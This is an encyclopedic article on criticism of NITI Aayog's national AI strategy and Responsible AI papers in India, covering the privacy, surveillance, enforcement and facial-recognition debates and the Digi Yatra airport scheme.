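# Criticism of NITI Aayog's AI strategy and Responsible AI papers

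## The 2018 AI strategy and the first objections

Between 2018 and 2023, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and three papers on its responsible use. Digital rights groups and researchers objected that NITI Aayog encouraged both the state and companies to use AI widely while leaving surveillance, data protection and enforcement to laws and bodies that did not exist.

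None of these papers binds anyone. The Union Cabinet created NITI Aayog by resolution in January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and no act of Parliament gives it powers. It advises ministries and state governments. It cannot make rules, hear complaints or impose fines, so a recommendation has legal effect only once Parliament, a ministry or a regulator acts on it. For data protection and AI policy the responsible ministry is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). NITI Aayog's AI papers are:

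- June 2018: "National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence", a discussion paper (the 2018 strategy)
- February 2021: Part 1 of the Responsible AI papers, on principles
- August 2021: Part 2, on putting the principles into operation
- November 2022: the draft of a third paper, on facial recognition, with the airport scheme Digi Yatra as its case study
- June 2023: the date on the final white paper on facial recognition

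Three Indian organisations recur among the critics. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is a digital rights group in New Delhi, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a research organisation, and SFLC.in is a legal group that works on digital rights. CIS published a detailed response to the 2018 strategy nine days after its release.

### The Puttaswamy test

Much of the criticism rests on a Supreme Court judgment of August 2017, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Nine judges held unanimously that the Indian constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The state may still limit that right if the limit passes each step of a test:

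1. **A basis in law.** A law must authorise the intrusion. A policy paper or a purchase contract is not enough.
2. **A legitimate aim.** The state must pursue a proper public purpose. Preventing crime counts, and so does encouraging innovation.
3. **Proportionality.** The means must have a rational connection to the aim, and must not intrude further than the aim requires.

One of the judges, Sanjay Kishan Kaul, also asked for procedural safeguards against abuse, which some lawyers treat as a fourth step. A surveillance system with no law authorizing it fails at the first step, however useful it may be. In June 2018 India had no general data protection law. A committee led by a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, was still drafting one, and Parliament did not pass the Digital Personal Data Protection Act until 2023.

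### What the strategy proposed

NITI Aayog released its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2018, according to SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!*. The finance minister had called for a national AI programme in that year's budget speech. The strategy used the slogan "#AIforAll" and prioritised five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. NITI Aayog reasoned that private investment alone would not produce the social benefits that AI could bring in these sectors.

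The strategy also proposed that India serve as an AI "garage" for emerging economies. Companies and institutions from around the world would develop products in India and then sell them in countries with similar problems. NITI Aayog wrote that solving a problem for India meant solving it for 40% or more of the world. Its example was an AI tool for the early diagnosis of tuberculosis, which its makers could refine in India and then take to South East Asia or Africa.

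To supply the data all this needed, NITI Aayog proposed a National AI Marketplace with separate sections for trading data, labelling it, and trading finished AI models. The data section would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central owner, so that hospitals or companies would not have to give their records to a single custodian. Ministries would open their datasets to the public, and the government might require companies to share data for "social good".

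A five-page chapter of the strategy dealt with ethics, privacy and security. On fairness, NITI Aayog warned that existing data may contain biases that have grown stronger over time, and suggested that developers identify these biases, assess their effects and look for ways to reduce them. On transparency, it asked for systems whose decisions people can understand, and advised against making disclosure of code the goal. It also listed seven privacy measures, including a data protection law, sectoral rules, self-regulation and a public awareness campaign.

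### Surveillance before suspicion

One paragraph in the pages on smart cities conflicted most sharply with constitutional law. NITI Aayog described command centres with "sophisticated surveillance systems" that could monitor people's movements and potential crimes. Software could also gather information from social media, it said, and predict activities that might disturb the public peace. As evidence, it reported that crime in Surat had fallen by 27% after AI-powered safety systems were introduced. It gave no time period or comparison with other cities, so the figure does not show that AI caused the fall.

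In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, the CIS response of 13 June, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) objected that such monitoring departs from due process and from the criminal-law principle of reasonable suspicion. Police ordinarily need some ground for suspecting a particular person before they intrude on that person's life. A system that tracks everyone and flags likely trouble monitors people before there is any suspicion, then generates suspicion from the monitoring. A judge who later reviews the case may be unable to find out why the software flagged anyone. The response also named freedom of expression and of assembly as rights at stake. The phrase "disrupt public peace" can cover a lawful demonstration as easily as a riot.

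The strategy's text supports this objection. The paragraph names no statute, no authorising official, and no limit on whom the police may watch or how long they may keep the data. Public safety would pass the second step of the Puttaswamy test, but the proposal offers nothing to satisfy the first and no details for a court to assess at the third. Abraham and colleagues credited NITI Aayog with recognising the effect on privacy, but the paragraph contains no such recognition. The Surat system was already in use, which weakens the possible defence that a discussion paper lists possibilities and that the law would come later.

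The privacy chapter does not fill the gap. It discusses companies that harvest consumer data or gain an unfair advantage by amassing it, but it presents the state mainly as the protector of privacy and hardly at all as a possible intruder.

In *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step*, the lawyer Asheeta Regidi (2018) noted that surveillance also appears elsewhere in the strategy, where NITI Aayog listed face detection for the traffic police among the uses of its marketplace. India also has predictive policing. According to SPRF's *AI Policing and Surveillance in India*, Delhi Police's Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System uses biased crime and complaint data to map hotspots and guide deployments. Such records reflect where people complain and where officers already patrol, as well as where crimes happen.

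### India as a test-bed

NITI Aayog called India an "ideal test-bed" and a perfect "playground" for developers. Abraham and colleagues responded that India had no comprehensive privacy law and had not settled how it would regulate AI, so new and possibly untested products could do unforeseen harm. They wrote that the government should not pursue leadership among developing countries by using Indians as test subjects.

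The critics' objection about "test subjects" holds on timing, even if one reads the wording charitably. The phrase is theirs, and NITI Aayog could fairly say that it meant a large and varied market in which to refine useful products. The strategy also called for a data protection law, but its recommendations neither made trials wait for that law nor set interim rules for them. NITI Aayog wrote in the introduction that it had been working with technology companies on agriculture and health projects since the start of the year.

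In *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Aneja (2019) noted that the Indian hospital group Manipal Hospitals had adopted IBM's Watson to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. Physicians warned of a strong risk of misdiagnosis, because Watson had learned from data on American patients. The case supports NITI Aayog's wish for products built on Indian data. It also counts against the garage idea, since a tool refined in India might not move "easily" to Africa, where the patients would differ again.

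### Fairness and transparency

Abraham and colleagues complained that NITI Aayog described the problem of fairness without offering any regulatory tools to address it. They named four: self-certification, certification by an industry body, discrimination impact assessments, and investigations by a privacy regulator. A discrimination impact assessment would require a developer or government department to check, before or during use, whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

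This charge is largely right. The strategy mentions impact assessments twice, once for privacy and once for damage caused by AI products, but the system's developers or users would carry them out themselves, and neither assessment covers discrimination. The strategy also proposes identifying and reducing bias but does not make anyone responsible for doing so. NITI Aayog itself called the approach "reactive".

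Abraham and colleagues also attacked the belief that AI systems correct their own biases as they train on more data. If they meant to attribute it to NITI Aayog, they were wrong. NITI Aayog criticised developers for assuming that algorithms are neutral, citing biased data. But it also suggested, without evidence, that handing some decisions to algorithms may well reduce discrimination.

Abraham and colleagues also objected that the strategy did not discuss biased historical data in an Indian setting. The strategy cites a suitable example, which Regidi highlighted, but does not discuss it in the passage on fairness. In an experiment in Andhra Pradesh, officials used data on gender, social and economic status, school results and teachers' skills to predict which pupils would drop out. If a model predicts that poor girls are more likely to drop out, teachers may give them extra help or may give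 up on them.

CIS and NITI Aayog disagreed outright on transparency. CIS wanted AI used by the government to be open to public audit, above all where it affects fundamental rights, and wanted source code to be available in some circumstances. NITI Aayog had considered disclosure of code and advised against it, because few clients of AI companies are experts and because people who know a system's parameters may game it. Gaming is a serious concern, for instance in fraud detection. The point about clients is weaker, because an auditor or a court-appointed expert can read code on behalf of people who cannot.

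### Privacy, consent and redress

The privacy objections need checking one at a time, because the CIS response was accurate on some and overstated others.

- **Data minimisation and purpose limitation.** Data minimisation means collecting no more than a task needs, and purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose that justified collecting it. Abraham and colleagues found no discussion of either. NITI Aayog did name data minimisation, in a list of seven principles from the Srikrishna Committee that it endorsed, but said nothing on how to square it with AI systems that improve with more data. It did not name purpose limitation. The nearest it came was a remark that people often consent without knowing what others will do with their data.
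- **The right to an explanation.** The response found no engagement with this either, which is too strong. NITI Aayog praised French law for giving people a right to an explanation of administrative decisions made by algorithm. It stopped short of recommending the same right for India.
- **Opting out of automated processing.** Here the charge stands. The chapter offers no right to refuse a decision made wholly by a machine, or to ask for a human one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which NITI Aayog held up as a benchmark, already contained such protection.
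- **Redress.** Abraham and colleagues called the strategy "completely silent" on it. The seven principles include deterrent penalties and structured enforcement, and a later passage deals with damages, so the silence was not complete. But NITI Aayog described no route by which a person could complain, have a decision corrected or receive compensation for a breach of privacy. Where it wrote of "grievance redressal", it meant chatbots that would handle complaints about public services.

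CIS also criticised the pages on data sharing for leaving out techniques such as pseudonymisation and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person from published data, usually by adding random noise. NITI Aayog had described it in a separate box in the privacy chapter and had called for anonymisation standards in the marketplace, so the criticism applies only to the data-sharing pages, not to the whole document. The omission matters most for compulsory sharing by companies. NITI Aayog's example of such sharing was individuals' travel patterns, which can reveal where a person lives, works and worships, but it attached no privacy condition to the proposal.

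Regidi asked whether people could see which of their records were on sale in the marketplace, or have them erased. NITI Aayog had written that a diagnostic centre would need patients' consent before selling their scans, and that patients might eventually be paid, but it had not addressed access or erasure.

These proposals rely heavily on consent, which Aneja doubted was adequate. Many Indians have had little schooling, and people have no real choice if they cannot read or understand a consent form. To address this, NITI Aayog proposed a campaign in several languages and lessons on privacy in schools and colleges. The campaign might help people understand a request for data, but it would not help someone who has to agree in order to receive treatment or a benefit.

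### Liability and self-regulation

NITI Aayog suggested a framework for deciding liability when AI causes harm. Courts would apply a negligence test instead of strict liability, so an injured person would have to show carelessness as well as damage. "Safe harbours" would limit the liability of developers who had taken proper steps in design, testing and monitoring. Each party would pay only for its own share of the harm, and nobody could sue over speculative damage or the fear of future damage.

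Every part of this favours the developer. Regidi noted that the negligence test would rely on developers' assessments of their own products, with no independent check. Regidi also worried about the "actual harm" rule in privacy cases. Someone whose medical records have leaked may suffer no measurable harm for years. Abraham and colleagues did not reject safe harbours but wanted testing and quality standards first, particularly in healthcare and autonomous transport. That order is sensible because a court cannot decide whether a developer took proper steps until someone has defined them.

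NITI Aayog modelled its approach to accountability on air accident investigations, in which experts find the part that failed and prevent a repetition. The response inaccurately described the strategy's aim as moving the debate on accountability from liability to explainability. The main weakness of the analogy is that aviation has official investigators with legal powers, and NITI Aayog proposed none for AI.

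CIS also asked for mandatory kill switches on AI systems that move in the physical world, and for a human in the loop wherever safety or human rights are at serious risk. NITI Aayog recommended neither, though it preferred driver-assistance technology to fully autonomous cars, partly because a driver can take back control immediately.

The critics' objection to self-regulation was only partly justified. Abraham and colleagues warned against relying on it too heavily, because India lacked strong industry bodies and nobody could enforce voluntary promises. They preferred the co-regulation recommended by an earlier expert group on privacy, in which industry drafts binding standards and a privacy commissioner approves and enforces them. NITI Aayog did want a law for personal data, and it placed self-regulation fifth among its seven measures. The objection is much stronger outside data protection,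 because fairness and transparency had no enforcer. The proposed ethics councils would sit inside the research centres they monitored, and their standards would not apply to a police force or hospital that bought a finished product.

### Who took part

Abraham and colleagues ended by objecting that the government had released the paper inconspicuously and without calling for public comments. NITI Aayog had described the strategy as an "essential pre-read" and promised wider consultation before the details were settled. Yet its chief executive, Amitabh Kant, also announced a task force for speedy implementation, as SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* records, and a promise of later consultation is worth less once implementation has begun.

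NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture and the software trade association NASSCOM for their contributions to the strategy, and thanked Accenture a second time for helping to produce the report. The acknowledgements name no digital rights group. The estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth by 2035 came from Accenture. NITI Aayog also took one appendix from McKinsey and credited another to the same firm.

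*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of national approaches, also concluded that the private sector had heavily influenced Indian AI policy, while the government rarely invited civil society or academics to take part. This slightly overstates the absence of academics in the case of the strategy, for which NITI Aayog also thanked a professor at the MIT Media Lab.

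CIS called the strategy well researched and a welcome step. It approved of the emphasis on public awareness and the plan for rules under which private firms could run the marketplace. It also judged the treatment of ethics more detailed than that in the government's previous effort, a report by a task force under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018), in *The AI Task Force Report*, date that report to 21 March 2018.

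### Marda's framework and the academic criticism

Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer, gave the scattered objections a common structure in *Artificial Intelligence Policy in India* (2018). Marda objected that policymakers in India and elsewhere first promote AI for growth and social good, and consider the limits of data-driven decisions only afterwards. Marda argued that these technical limits, and the social and ethical problems that follow from them, should shape a policy's goals. The article proposes examining machine learning at three stages: the data, the model, and the application.

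The Andhra Pradesh experiment can illustrate the method. At the data stage, one would ask which children are missing from the school records and whether "socio-economic status" stands in for caste. At the model stage, one would ask what the system optimises, how often it errs for different groups, and whether anyone can explain a prediction. At the application stage, one would ask what a school does once a child's name appears on the list. NITI Aayog's fairness passage deals mostly with the data, and its transparency passage mostly with the model. The application stage is the least developed part of the strategy, although a prediction at that stage can lead to a police visit or the loss of a job.

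On the data stage, Aneja noted that women made up less than 30% of India's internet users and that only 14% of women in rural India owned a mobile phone. Many people find work, healthcare and support through informal channels that leave no records, so getting more of them online would not by itself produce usable data. NITI Aayog had named the lack of good data as a barrier to adopting AI. Aneja also saw this as a reason to expect that AI would serve some Indians badly in the sectors the strategy put first.

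Aneja also disagreed with NITI Aayog about jobs. The strategy presented data labelling as work that could absorb a large part of the workforce displaced by automation, and suggested tax holidays to encourage it. Aneja considered it a new class of low-skilled, badly paid work, and doubted that middle-aged workers could retrain fast enough for anything better. NITI Aayog gave no wage figures for labelling, so it based its claim that the work could replace lost jobs only on the number of jobs.

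The review by Daly and colleagues was harsher than the CIS response. It found that the strategy and the task force report mentioned ethics but did not engage meaningfully with fundamental rights, fairness, inclusion or the limits of data-driven decisions. Marda co-wrote the review, so it does not independently confirm the 2018 article. The verdict on fairness is severe, given that NITI Aayog did explain how biased data produce biased systems. The verdict on fundamental rights is easier to defend, because NITI Aayog mentioned the Supreme Court's recognition of privacy in its paragraph on public awareness but did not apply it to its own surveillance proposals. When Daly and colleagues wrote in June 2019, the government had not yet published any ethical principles for AI, and they expected some to follow shortly.

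## The principles of 2020–2021 and the question of who enforces them

In July 2020, NITI Aayog released the ethical principles that Daly and colleagues were expecting, in a set of draft slides titled *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020). It released a second draft, on enforcement, in November and the final Parts 1 and 2 in 2021. Between the two drafts, a committee led by the government's principal scientific adviser settled a long dispute over who should lead on AI. It chose MeitY, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. NITI Aayog was therefore advising on a policy that MeitY would have to carry out.

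### Seven principles from the Constitution

Part 1, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), sets out seven principles:

1. **Safety and reliability.** AI should work as intended, with monitoring throughout its life and arrangements to compensate people it harms.
2. **Equality.** A system must treat people alike if their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** It should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, or deepen divisions such as those of religion, caste and sex. Anyone it turns down should have an affordable way to complain.
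4. **Privacy and security.** The data used to train a system must stay private and secure, and only authorised people may have access to it.
5. **Transparency.** Developers should record a system's design and workings and open them to outside audit "to the extent possible".
6. **Accountability.** Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions, and should assess risks, arrange audits and provide a way to complain.
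7. **Positive human values.** AI should promote such values and not disturb "social harmony".

To draw up this list, NITI Aayog collected examples of AI in use and the harm it had caused. It sorted the risks into seven that arise from a particular system, such as bias or wrongful exclusion from benefits, and two that affect society, job losses and malicious psychological profiling. It then related the risks to the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality, Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination, and Article 21 protects life, which the courts have read to include privacy and healthcare. Article 38 directs the state to reduce economic inequality.

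NITI Aayog linked these provisions through "constitutional morality", the doctrine that courts should uphold the Constitution's values even when majority opinion opposes them. It cited *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar* as Supreme Court rulings. The Supreme Court did decriminalise consensual gay sex in *Navtej Johar* in 2018, but *Naz Foundation* was a Delhi High Court judgment that the Supreme Court overturned in 2013.

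NITI Aayog derived the principles loosely, summarising the articles and then listing the principles without tracing each one to an article. The seventh principle fits badly with constitutional morality, because a minority that claims its rights may well upset what the majority regards as social harmony. The summary also omits Article 19, which protects speech and assembly, although CIS had raised both rights in 2018. The privacy principle covers only training data, not the people a finished camera system watches, and it omits the Puttaswamy test's requirement of a basis in law.

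### Who helped to write the papers

The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution was "knowledge partner" for both parts, a role the World Economic Forum (2020) had publicised during the first consultation. Part 1 also acknowledges "Legal inputs enabled by Microsoft", without explaining whether Microsoft's own lawyers did the work or it paid outside lawyers. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas provided the legal inputs for Part 2. NITI Aayog thanked Google in both parts, along with academics, the engineering association IEEE and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank. Neither part's acknowledgements include CIS, IFF or SFLC.in.

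Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, since it sells AI services and would have to comply with any binding rules. The papers do not link any particular passage to the company. The legal chapter of Part 1 favours soft measures, on the grounds that regulation has not kept pace with technology and that countries generally reserve binding law for matters they understand well. Singapore and the United States were taking a similar line at the time, so this preference can be explained without Microsoft's involvement.

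### The CIS comments on the first draft

On 14 August 2020, CIS published *Comments on the Working Document* by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020). They praised NITI Aayog for deriving its principles from fundamental rights, where earlier policy papers had paid lip service to vaguer notions such as "ethical AI". A court can strike down a government decision for violating a fundamental right, but not merely for breaking an ethical guideline.

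The draft included the question of whether the "users" of a system could understand its decisions. Mohandas and colleagues pointed out that the user of a predictive policing system is a police officer, while the people it affects are those the police watch or stop. The officer could therefore fully understand the system's decisions while no one else understood them.

NITI Aayog noted that the state would have to explain administrative decisions made with AI. Mohandas and colleagues agreed, but considered this too weak a standard, because an explanation does not correct the imbalance of power between an official and a citizen. They contrasted policing with farming, where the farmer who receives an alert is both the user and the beneficiary. Where power is unequal, they wanted AI only to assist a person or body that makes the final decision. Automation bias, which NITI Aayog described in Part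 1, weakens this safeguard because people tend to trust a machine too much. An official with hundreds of files and no time to check them may approve whatever the software suggests.

**Public-private projects.** Mohandas and colleagues argued that the state remains answerable for violations of fundamental rights when a company carries out a public function for it. They asked for contracts that settle who is liable, how often audits take place, and whether the company may have to disclose source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court. They said clear terms would also help companies, which could see their obligations before signing. Their complaint that NITI Aayog had given no thought to holding private firms accountable was too strong. The slides cited the Consumer Protection Act and called for a framework to assign accountability, though they did not describe one.

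Mohandas and colleagues asked NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on AI wherever the potential for harm is high and nobody can yet predict the effects, including in policing and judicial functions. The case for this is strong where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. But they wanted the moratorium to last until the effects could be "fully determined", which may be impossible for a system that nobody is using. They did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

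The submission also repeated the objection to India as an "AI garage", and asked for complaint procedures that people could use without digital tools.

### The enforcement draft of November 2020

NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll* proposed different levels of control for different risks, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Its example was face recognition, which can be used for unlocking a phone or for surveillance.

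A new Council for Ethics and Technology would oversee the system. It would update the principles, support research, issue guidelines and model procurement documents, promote training, coordinate regulators and represent India abroad. Its members would include technical, legal and social science experts and representatives of industry and civil society. The council would only advise, and NITI Aayog considered existing regulators best placed to enforce rules, giving examples from health and finance.

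This arrangement works best where a strong regulator already exists. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), for instance, had required financial firms to report their AI systems since 2019. The police and most welfare departments have no comparable outside regulator, and they make some of the decisions that worried CIS most.

The draft partly filled this gap for government systems with a second layer of oversight. A department could set up an ethics committee when it bought an AI system, and the committee would be accountable for compliance with the principles. It would assess possible harm, recommend whether to approve the system, decide whether it needed an external audit, and ensure that people had an affordable way to complain and that whistleblowers were protected. Its members would include someone from the community concerned, and none could have a conflict of interest.

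Private firms would mostly regulate themselves. For high-risk uses, the council and sector regulators could require compliance, and a firm would show it had complied through its own declaration or an independent audit. NITI Aayog had not decided how to identify these uses and asked the public for suggestions.

### SFLC.in and IFF on enforcement

SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* objected that the mechanism would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" because no law on AI backed it. SFLC.in described the oversight body as the enforcer, which was not quite what NITI Aayog had proposed. But the objection applies equally to the existing regulators, because they can enforce only the rules they have, and few of those dealt with AI.

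SFLC.in also found no clear remedy for citizens harmed by an AI system. The ethics committees would have had to ensure one, but NITI Aayog had not worked out what a complainant could obtain or where to appeal. SFLC.in asked how the new body would relate to SEBI, the Reserve Bank of India and the proposed Data Protection Authority. NITI Aayog had given the council the job of preventing inconsistent policies, but the council would only advise and could not settle a dispute between regulators.

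The complaint about consultation was weaker. NITI Aayog first allowed 27 days for comments, fewer than the 30 in the government's policy on consulting before legislation. But the slides were not a bill, and NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 15 January 2021. SFLC.in had a better point about the format, since the slides left out much of the detail the public would have needed in order to comment.

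The Internet Freedom Foundation, in *Going beyond hashtags*, raised four issues:

- the need for concrete overarching principles
- the extent of the oversight body's role
- robust regulation of the private sector
- restrictions on certain uses of AI, based on an assessment of their risks

It is fair to criticise principles such as "positive human values", which no auditor could check. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) called for robust regulation, directly opposing NITI Aayog's view that voluntary self-regulation was a good starting point. NITI Aayog's draft would have let an ethics committee recommend against a government system, but it did not rule out any use in advance.

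### The industry submissions

BSA, a lobby group for the global software industry whose members included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Intel, wanted less enforcement. In a letter of 14 January 2021, BSA (2021) welcomed the advisory council and the risk-based approach, but asked NITI Aayog to remove references to "enforcement mechanisms". It argued that prescriptive rules could be counterproductive while the technology was changing fast. It also wanted procurement guidelines only for high-risk uses, no preference for Indian products, international standards instead of local ones, and no compulsory data sharing.

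Some of these requests have merits beyond serving the members' interests. Separate national standards can raise costs for small Indian exporters as well as for Microsoft. But international standards may not require tests for caste discrimination, and a procurement rule limited to high-risk uses works only if someone first identifies those uses correctly.

The trade association NASSCOM was at first unsure about the council. In *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), it asked members to consider whether such a body was needed yet. It arranged a meeting between industry leaders and NITI Aayog on 9 December and sent its comments on 15 December. NASSCOM proposed a five-level model from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, in which the rules tighten as the potential for harm grows, up to a ban at the highest level. It also warned that India needed more qualified auditors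 before it could rely on independent audits, a practical problem that the rights groups' summaries did not mention.

### What changed in the final papers

Satish and Syal (2021) wrote Part 2 of the *Approach Document for India* for NITI Aayog. The table compares the main requests with the text of the two final parts.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consider affected people as well as users | Mohandas and colleagues | Adopted: "users" became "relevant stakeholders" |
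| Design AI to enable fundamental rights | Mohandas and colleagues | Adopted, in almost the same words |
| Leave final decisions to people | Mohandas and colleagues | Softened to advice on human involvement in high-harm decisions |
| Settle liability in contracts | Mohandas and colleagues | Partly adopted, but without disclosure of source code in court |
| Consider a moratorium | Mohandas and colleagues | Ignored |
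| Give citizens a clear remedy | SFLC.in | Softened to a general call for complaint procedures |
| Regulate private firms robustly | Internet Freedom Foundation | Little change: self-regulation for low risks, possible mandates for high risks |
| Remove references to enforcement | BSA | Adopted in the title, but not throughout the text |
| Limit procurement rules to high-risk uses | BSA | Rejected |
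| Avoid local standards | BSA | Rejected |
| Use the German risk model | NASSCOM | Partly adopted: the general rule, but not the five levels |
| Develop a market for auditors | NASSCOM | Ignored |

CIS had the clearest influence on the wording. The July draft was based on the idea that AI should be "used beneficially". Part 1 replaced this with the principle that AI systems should be designed in a manner that "enables fundamental rights", which closely follows a sentence in the CIS comments. The change did not affect enforcement. NITI Aayog also dropped the draft's claim that legal protection "largely exists" and acknowledged that some uses might need new laws.

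Satish and Syal recommended sandboxes and controlled deployments where risks are unclear, rather than a moratorium. A sandbox lets a developer test a product under supervision and relaxed rules. This provides a way to gather evidence, but a trial of predictive policing still exposes real people to the police. Part 2 also lists AI tools for the Supreme Court and face recognition for finding missing persons as ways to uphold rights and improve efficiency.

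BSA did not get everything it wanted, so the comparison does not show that industry dictated the result. NITI Aayog recommended responsible AI practices for all government purchases, not only risky ones, and wanted standards that reflected Indian social conditions. The largest change, however, weakened enforcement. NITI Aayog replaced the ethics committees of the November draft with expert panels that a department may set up for some projects. It also dropped the committees' duties to ensure a way to complain and to protect whistleblowers, along with the seat for the affected community.

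BSA had not asked for this in its letter. CIS had called the committees a good idea but wanted to know where they would fit into government. Satish and Syal warned against complicating procurement with more layers of regulation. Their concern about delay is reasonable, but nobody was left specifically accountable for whether a government system followed the principles. Part 1's voluntary self-assessment guide still recommends an ethics committee and a complaints procedure.

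### Gaps in the final papers

Than, Gupta and Jauhar (2021), in *Critical Analysis of "Responsible AI #AIforAll"*, examined the text of the approach document for omissions and errors. They noted that most empirical research on AI ethics policies had used documents from governments in the Global North. They reported a lack of Indian context, deterministic framing, epistemic incompleteness and inaccuracies. "Deterministic framing" usually means presenting a technology's spread as inevitable, and "epistemic incompleteness" suggests that relevant kinds of knowledge are missing. Jauhar had earlier reviewed the enforcement draft for the Vidhi Centre.

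Part 1 supports several of these findings. NITI Aayog wrote that it expected AI to become "ingrained and integrated with society", without asking whether some uses should go ahead. Its Indian examples are mostly successes or promising trials, such as the 1,100 cameras that monitored crowds at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage. Most of its examples of harm are foreign, including Amazon's biased recruitment tool and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. One exception is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the data of 562,455 Facebook users in India. Its misattribution of the *Naz Foundation* judgment is an inaccuracy that anyone can check.

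The Observer Research Foundation was more favourable, calling NITI Aayog's approach creditable. But it noted that neither part defined levels of risk, although the whole approach depended on them. NITI Aayog also did not explain how systems already in use, such as face recognition for school attendance in Delhi and Tamil Nadu, would comply with the principles. The foundation also wanted criteria for choosing the council's members. Part 2 lists ten kinds of member, from lawyers to a national security expert, but does not specify who would appoint them or how to keep them independent.

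### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a widow applies for a government pension, and an AI system wrongly marks her as ineligible. NITI Aayog recognised this danger in Part 1 and gave an example of how to reduce it. In India's public health insurance scheme, software flags suspicious claims for an investigator to review. The patient still receives treatment, and only the hospital's payment is delayed. The tender gave 8% of its marks for the ability to learn from feedback, reduce false alarms and handle errors. Under the insurance scheme's design, an official would check the widow's case before the software's decision could affect her pension.

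If the pension department has not adopted this design, she has several possible routes:

- **The department.** The principles call for an accessible complaints procedure, but they are not law, so she cannot enforce them. She would have to use whatever procedure the pension scheme already has. For subsidised food she would be better off, because the National Food Security Act 2013 provides for district grievance officers and state food commissions.
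- **The Council for Ethics and Technology.** NITI Aayog did not propose that it hear complaints or overturn decisions.
- **A consumer commission.** The July draft cited the Consumer Protection Act as an accountability law, but the act excludes services that are free of charge, so it would probably not cover her pension.
- **A request for information.** Under the Right to Information Act 2005 she can ask the department for her records and the criteria it used. The department may refuse to release a vendor's code if it is commercially confidential, and disclosure would not restore the pension.
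- **The High Court.** She can argue that the refusal was arbitrary, and so violated her right to equality, or that the department gave no proper reasons. Satish and Syal cited a 1976 Supreme Court judgment that requires administrative authorities to give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders.

The High Court offers the strongest remedy, since it can cancel the refusal and order a new decision. This remedy existed before any of these papers, which weakens SFLC.in's complaint in its broadest form, that citizens had no remedy. But NITI Aayog acknowledged in Part 1 that an opaque decision is hard to challenge in court, because the person may not be able to work out the grounds. The widow would also need a lawyer, and the case could cost more than the pension is worth.

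Later policy has not created a simpler route specific to AI. The 2023 data protection law adds no separate approval or audit regime for AI, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). MeitY's voluntary guidelines of November 2025 have in practice superseded NITI Aayog's earlier policy work, as the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) observed.

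## The 2022–2023 paper on facial recognition and Digi Yatra

In November 2022 NITI Aayog tested its seven principles on a real system for the first time. *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft discussion paper on facial recognition, uses the airport scheme Digi Yatra as its case study and makes recommendations for later uses of the technology. The public had until 30 November to comment. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy was the paper's "knowledge partner", and one of its four contributors was Ameen Jauhar, who had co-written the critical analysis of the 2021 approach document.

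### Verification and identification

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, converts its features into numbers, and compares them with the numbers from stored photographs. It reports a match if the resulting similarity score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold means the system accepts fewer strangers but rejects more people who are who they claim to be.

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. Identification, or 1:n matching, searches a database of faces for a match, as when the police check a person on camera against a watchlist.

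NITI Aayog considered identification riskier than verification. People usually do not know that a camera is capturing them, and poor light or an awkward angle makes errors more likely. False matches also become more likely as the database grows. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Verification makes one comparison, so the risk of a false match is one in a million. A search through ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

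NITI Aayog also divided uses of facial recognition into "non-security" ones, mostly verification with consent, and "security" ones, mostly identification without consent. Some uses don't fit this division. NITI Aayog's list of Indian systems includes one in Vijayawada that checks the attendance of sanitation workers, who can hardly refuse their employer.

### How Digi Yatra works

Digi Yatra lets passengers use their faces in place of documents at airport checkpoints. In the design that NITI Aayog described, a journey has four stages:

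1. **Enrolment.** The passenger installs an app and proves their identity with Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. The app then stores a digital credential on the phone.
2. **Sharing.** The passenger shares the credential and travel details with the airport, which uses a blockchain to help check that the credential is genuine.
3. **Checks.** Cameras at the checkpoints compare the passenger's face with the image they enrolled.
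4. **Deletion.** The airport deletes the facial data 24 hours after the flight leaves.

The scheme is voluntary. Passengers who do not join, or whom the cameras fail to recognise, can show their documents to the airport security force.

The Digi Yatra Foundation, a non-profit company founded in 2019, runs the scheme. Because it is a company, it has to follow India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data, which cover biometrics. But the scheme's privacy guidelines allowed the airport system to change the deletion setting for security reasons and to share passengers' data with any security or government agency. NITI Aayog asked for written limits on both provisions. It also objected to letting the "head of the family" consent on behalf of a spouse or dependent parents.

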